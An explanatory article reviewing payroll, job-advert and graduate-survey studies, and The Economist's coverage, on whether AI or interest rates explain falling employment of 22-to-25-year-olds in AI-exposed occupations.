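If AI is hurting beginners in only some occupations, detecting the harm requires data on a great many young workers and their occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses the records of ADP, America's largest payroll-processing firm. Much of the later argument about AI and young workers, including The Economist's, responds to this study.

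### What the payroll records show

The main sample covers 3.5m to 5m full-time workers a month, including 250,000 to 350,000 aged 22 to 25. It includes only firms that used ADP throughout the period, starting in January 2021, so firms that join or leave ADP don't distort the count. By comparison, the government's monthly household survey reaches only about 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages.

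The researchers matched job titles to standard occupations, ranked these by Eloundou's AI exposure scores and divided them into fifths. Software developers and customer-service agents are among the most exposed, while cleaners and construction labourers are in the least exposed fifth. They then tracked employment in each fifth for six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over.

Only the youngest workers showed a large gap in employment trends between more and less exposed jobs. By September 2025 the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, while the number of older developers had grown. Across all occupations, the first version of the study, in August 2025, estimated a 13% relative fall in employment for young workers in the most exposed jobs. The November version, with two more months of data, raised the estimate to 16%.

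### Comparing jobs inside one firm

Both figures come from a regression that compares jobs within the same firm in the same month. In a slightly condensed form, it is:

log E[y(f,q,t)] = α(f,q) + β(f,t) + γ(q,t)

Here y(f,q,t) is the number of young workers that firm f employs in exposure fifth q in month t, and E[ ] is its expected value. The term α(f,q) allows for the firm's usual mix of jobs. The term β(f,t) absorbs anything that changes the firm's employment that month by the same proportion in every fifth. The term γ(q,t) is the change in a fifth's employment since October 2022 relative to the least exposed fifth. A γ of −0.17 means a relative fall of about 16%. The researchers ran the regression separately for each age group, so it compares young workers with each other.

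To illustrate what this achieves, suppose a software firm and a hospital group each employ 100 young people. Credit becomes expensive, and the software firm, which depends on borrowing, cuts every kind of job by 30%. The hospital group's staffing doesn't change.

| Young workers (invented numbers) | Exposed jobs, before and after | Less exposed jobs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 90 → 63 | 10 → 7 |
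| Hospital group | 10 → 10 | 90 → 90 |
| Both together | 100 → 73 | 100 → 97 |

Within each firm, exposed and less exposed jobs changed by the same proportion, so γ is zero, even though exposed jobs end up 25% behind in the combined totals. The regression has correctly removed the effect of high interest rates, which could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Now suppose the software firm cancels new products because interest rates have risen. It goes from 90 young programmers to 63 but keeps all ten of its young cleaners and warehouse staff. The regression now shows a 30% fall in young programmers relative to the firm's other young workers, although AI still had no effect. The regression can't separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates if higher rates hit exposed jobs harder than other jobs in the same firm.

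### The Economist's case against blaming AI

The Economist discussed the study in *Don't blame AI for your job woes*, published in early November 2025, after Amazon, Target and UPS had together announced more than 30,000 white-collar job cuts. The article accepted the 13% figure and also cited Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard University, who found that firms recruiting for generative-AI roles had cut junior hiring more sharply than other firms.

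But it described the 13% as a fall compared with "older colleagues", which is not what the regression measures. The difference matters because an economic slowdown usually hurts young workers more than older ones, but it is harder to see why it would hurt young programmers more than young cleaners.

The Economist countered these studies with broader evidence. The Economic Innovation Group, a think-tank, calculated that unemployment among the most exposed fifth of workers rose by 0.3 percentage points between 2022 and mid-2025, compared with nearly one point among the least exposed. The effect on young graduates in exposed jobs was similarly small. The Yale Budget Lab found no discernible shift in America's mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release.

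Neither finding rules out a fall in junior hiring. An occupation's unemployment rate normally counts people whose last job was in that occupation, so a graduate who has never worked as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. The mix of occupations covers workers of every age, so a fall in hiring of young workers may not show up in it.

The Economist offered two other causes. The first was the end of the post-pandemic boom, after which openings for software developers slumped, having more than doubled. The second was the business cycle. In the summer of 2022 America had a record two job openings for every unemployed person, and the labour market had cooled since. The paper's analysis found that youth unemployment typically rises one-and-a-half to two times as fast as overall unemployment in a downturn. It concluded that AI was "not yet taking young professionals' jobs".

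The business cycle can explain why young people lost ground, and the end of the boom can explain why technology and consulting did. Explaining the Stanford result requires both, plus a reason why older workers in the same occupations did not lose ground. The article gave no such reason, but two economists at Google did two months later.

### Rates rose eight months before ChatGPT

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. A comparison that starts in late 2022 may therefore reflect the delayed effects of higher rates as well as the effects of AI.

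Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argued that interest rates were a more plausible cause than AI. They analysed more than 238m American job advertisements and found that openings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. Advertisements for junior and senior posts fell roughly in parallel, and the junior ones stabilised sooner. If AI were replacing beginners, junior openings should have fallen further than senior ones.

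They also thought AI could not have reduced employment so quickly. Almost half the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only started letting firms build ChatGPT into their own software that March, and it did not release its corporate version, with assurances about data privacy, until August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 6% of large firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

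To explain why only the young lost out, Iscenko and Curto Millet imagined an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. Employers stop hiring for a year but dismiss nobody. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the 22-to-25 group, and no new 22-year-olds replace them, so the group shrinks by a quarter. Each older group gains as many people as it loses. A hiring freeze that treats all ages alike can therefore look as if it targets young workers.

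This is the strongest part of their case. The link to interest rates is weaker. It rests mainly on timing and on the fact that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, sectors the two economists consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Google also has an interest in AI not being blamed.

Other researchers have confirmed the early start. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment-insurance records to estimate how likely workers in each occupation were to be claiming benefits. The risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's launch. But the job market was unusually strong in early 2022, so part of the rise was a return to normal. New graduates also often can't claim these benefits.

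Frank and his colleagues therefore also examined 10.6m LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT appeared, people who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were already entering the most exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates. Using 3m university syllabuses, the researchers found that after ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed tasks found their first jobs sooner and earned slightly more in them. This is evidence against the view that AI has made such skills worthless, though students who choose those courses may differ in other ways.

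Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026) reached a similar conclusion for the New York Fed in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?* They wrote on its blog, Liberty Street Economics, that advertisements for exposed jobs were already falling behind before 2022, with no clear break afterwards, and that the gap stopped widening after 2023.

### The Stanford researchers' answer

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied that the jobs most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. When they split occupations into those more and less sensitive to rates, young workers in exposed jobs did worse in both halves.

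They also conceded that other factors probably caused at least part of the decline before 2024. In the regression that compares jobs within firms, the fall becomes statistically significant only in that year. With this large concession, they gave up the story of a collapse that began with ChatGPT. But the later date also removes the objection that firms could not have adopted AI so quickly, because by 2024 firms had had more time and better tools.

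Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August with newer data, and now emphasise a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If each group started at 100, the exposed group ended at 89 and the other at 110, a gap of 19%. The earlier figures of 13% and 16% came from the regression, so they don't form a trend with the 19%. On the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

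The revision deals with several rival explanations:

- **Interest rates:** Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth grew 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. Allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to rates left this almost unchanged. The sensitivity measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected office work.
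- **The pandemic boom:** Exposed jobs did surge ahead in 2020, as The Economist's account implies. But they had returned to roughly their 2018–19 position relative to other jobs by November 2022, and then kept falling.
- **Remote work:** Lambert and Schindler had found that the effect of AI mostly disappeared once they allowed for remote work. With a similar method and the ADP data, the Stanford researchers found the reverse.
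- **Education:** Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap, from 18 points to 9. Something else may be hurting graduate jobs, or AI may be hurting them precisely because they rely on what people learn from books.

The revision also weakened the evidence behind the original headlines. The researchers improved how they matched occupations and filled in missing job titles. When they applied the first version's rules for selecting firms, the fall within firms for the most exposed fifth shrank by more than half, to about 5%, and was no longer statistically significant. The next most exposed fifth still showed a significant fall of about 12%.

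A comparison based on how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is more persuasive. Youth employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand whole tasks to it. Employment did not fall in the same way where people mainly use it to learn, or to check or improve their own work. The link between automation and falling employment was steadily weaker among older workers. Interest rates don't obviously explain that pattern.

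### Why the gap kept widening

"Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) in June. The gap kept widening after interest rates stopped rising and then fell, which he and his colleagues treat as evidence that rates are not the cause.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because employment responds slowly to a change in hiring. If employers hire 100 people aged 22 every year and keep them all, they have 400 workers aged 22 to 25. If they cut hiring to 80 a year in 2022, the group shrinks to 380 in 2023 and keeps shrinking by 20 a year until it reaches 320 in 2026. Real adjustment would be quicker, since many people start these jobs at 23 or later, but the gap in employment could still keep growing after the gap in job advertisements had stopped growing.

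Interest rates are a weaker explanation for why hiring stayed low. If expensive credit caused the cut, employers should have started recruiting young people again as rates came down, but the Stanford data show no such recovery. Departures fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in others, so the problem is recruitment rather than dismissal. The researchers also found a similar split between exposed and other work among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where the ageing effect should differ less between the two.

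*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025 to changes in monetary policy. It uses US Census Bureau records that link employers to their workers, so its results don't depend on which firms use ADP. It finds that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. But hiring fell immediately after the release, so soon that AI is a doubtful explanation for the first part of the drop.

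Interest rates and AI may both have played a part. Sweden's central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released, and researchers writing in ProMarket used that gap to separate the two effects. They attributed the overall fall in Swedish job advertisements to monetary policy, but concluded that AI was changing who got hired. The American evidence fits a similar account, in which higher rates and the end of the boom started the fall in hiring and AI helped to prolong it for beginners. AI's role in that account is still much less certain than that of rates and the end of the boom.

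### The Economist changes its reading

Six months after telling readers not to blame AI, The Economist published *Is AI putting graduates out of work already?* online on 13 May 2026. A copy of its web page gives the print headline as "Rage against the machine". The article cited the Stanford study, this time correctly comparing young workers in exposed jobs with those in less exposed ones, and contrasted it with the work of Iscenko and Curto Millet and of Frank and his colleagues. It also presented its own new evidence.

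The Economist used ten years of surveys in which American universities asked recent graduates whether they were working, unemployed or in graduate school. It ranked subjects by AI exposure and compared the classes of 2022 and 2024. The share in full-time work fell by 1.5 percentage points in the least exposed fifth of subjects, which includes education, philosophy and civil engineering. It fell by 6.6 points in the most exposed fifth, which includes computer science and information science. The Economist concluded that AI "may indeed be harming some graduates' job prospects".

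Data for the class of 2025 came from only 13 universities. At those universities, the full-time employment rate among graduates in the most exposed subjects fell from nearly 70% to 55% in three years, after being stable before 2022. The earlier stability makes the figures more convincing, because the rate should have risen first if the hiring boom had inflated the starting point. It also distinguishes this drop from the slow decline in graduates' advantage that began long before ChatGPT.

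The surveys can't separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates any better than the payroll data can. The most exposed subjects are mostly in computing, so the slump in technology hiring that The Economist had blamed in November could have caused much of the difference. Some of the fall could also be due to graduates staying on to study. The Economist's interpretation therefore changed more than the evidence did, although the drop for the class of 2025 came late enough for AI to be a plausible cause.

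### How a national total can hide the fall

This is consistent with the calm in the national figures. If 80 of every 1,000 American workers are aged 22 to 25, about 28 of them work in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, based on the household survey's share of about 35% for that age group. If there were 19% fewer of these young workers than there would otherwise have been, about five jobs would be missing, or half a percent of all employment.

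American payrolls grew by 3.1% between November 2022 and June 2026, so the missing jobs equal about seven months of growth. If all five people were unemployed, the unemployment rate would be half a percentage point higher, but many would find other work or stay in education. The white-collar share would fall by half a point at most. In the ADP sample, employment across all ages grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

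The true national effect is probably smaller than in this example, because the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by about 13 percentage points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, the difference was about two points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where young workers in exposed jobs fell behind by more than 20 points. They differ most for education, health care and public administration, partly because of changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. If the national gap were only two points, about half a job would be missing for every 1,000 workers.
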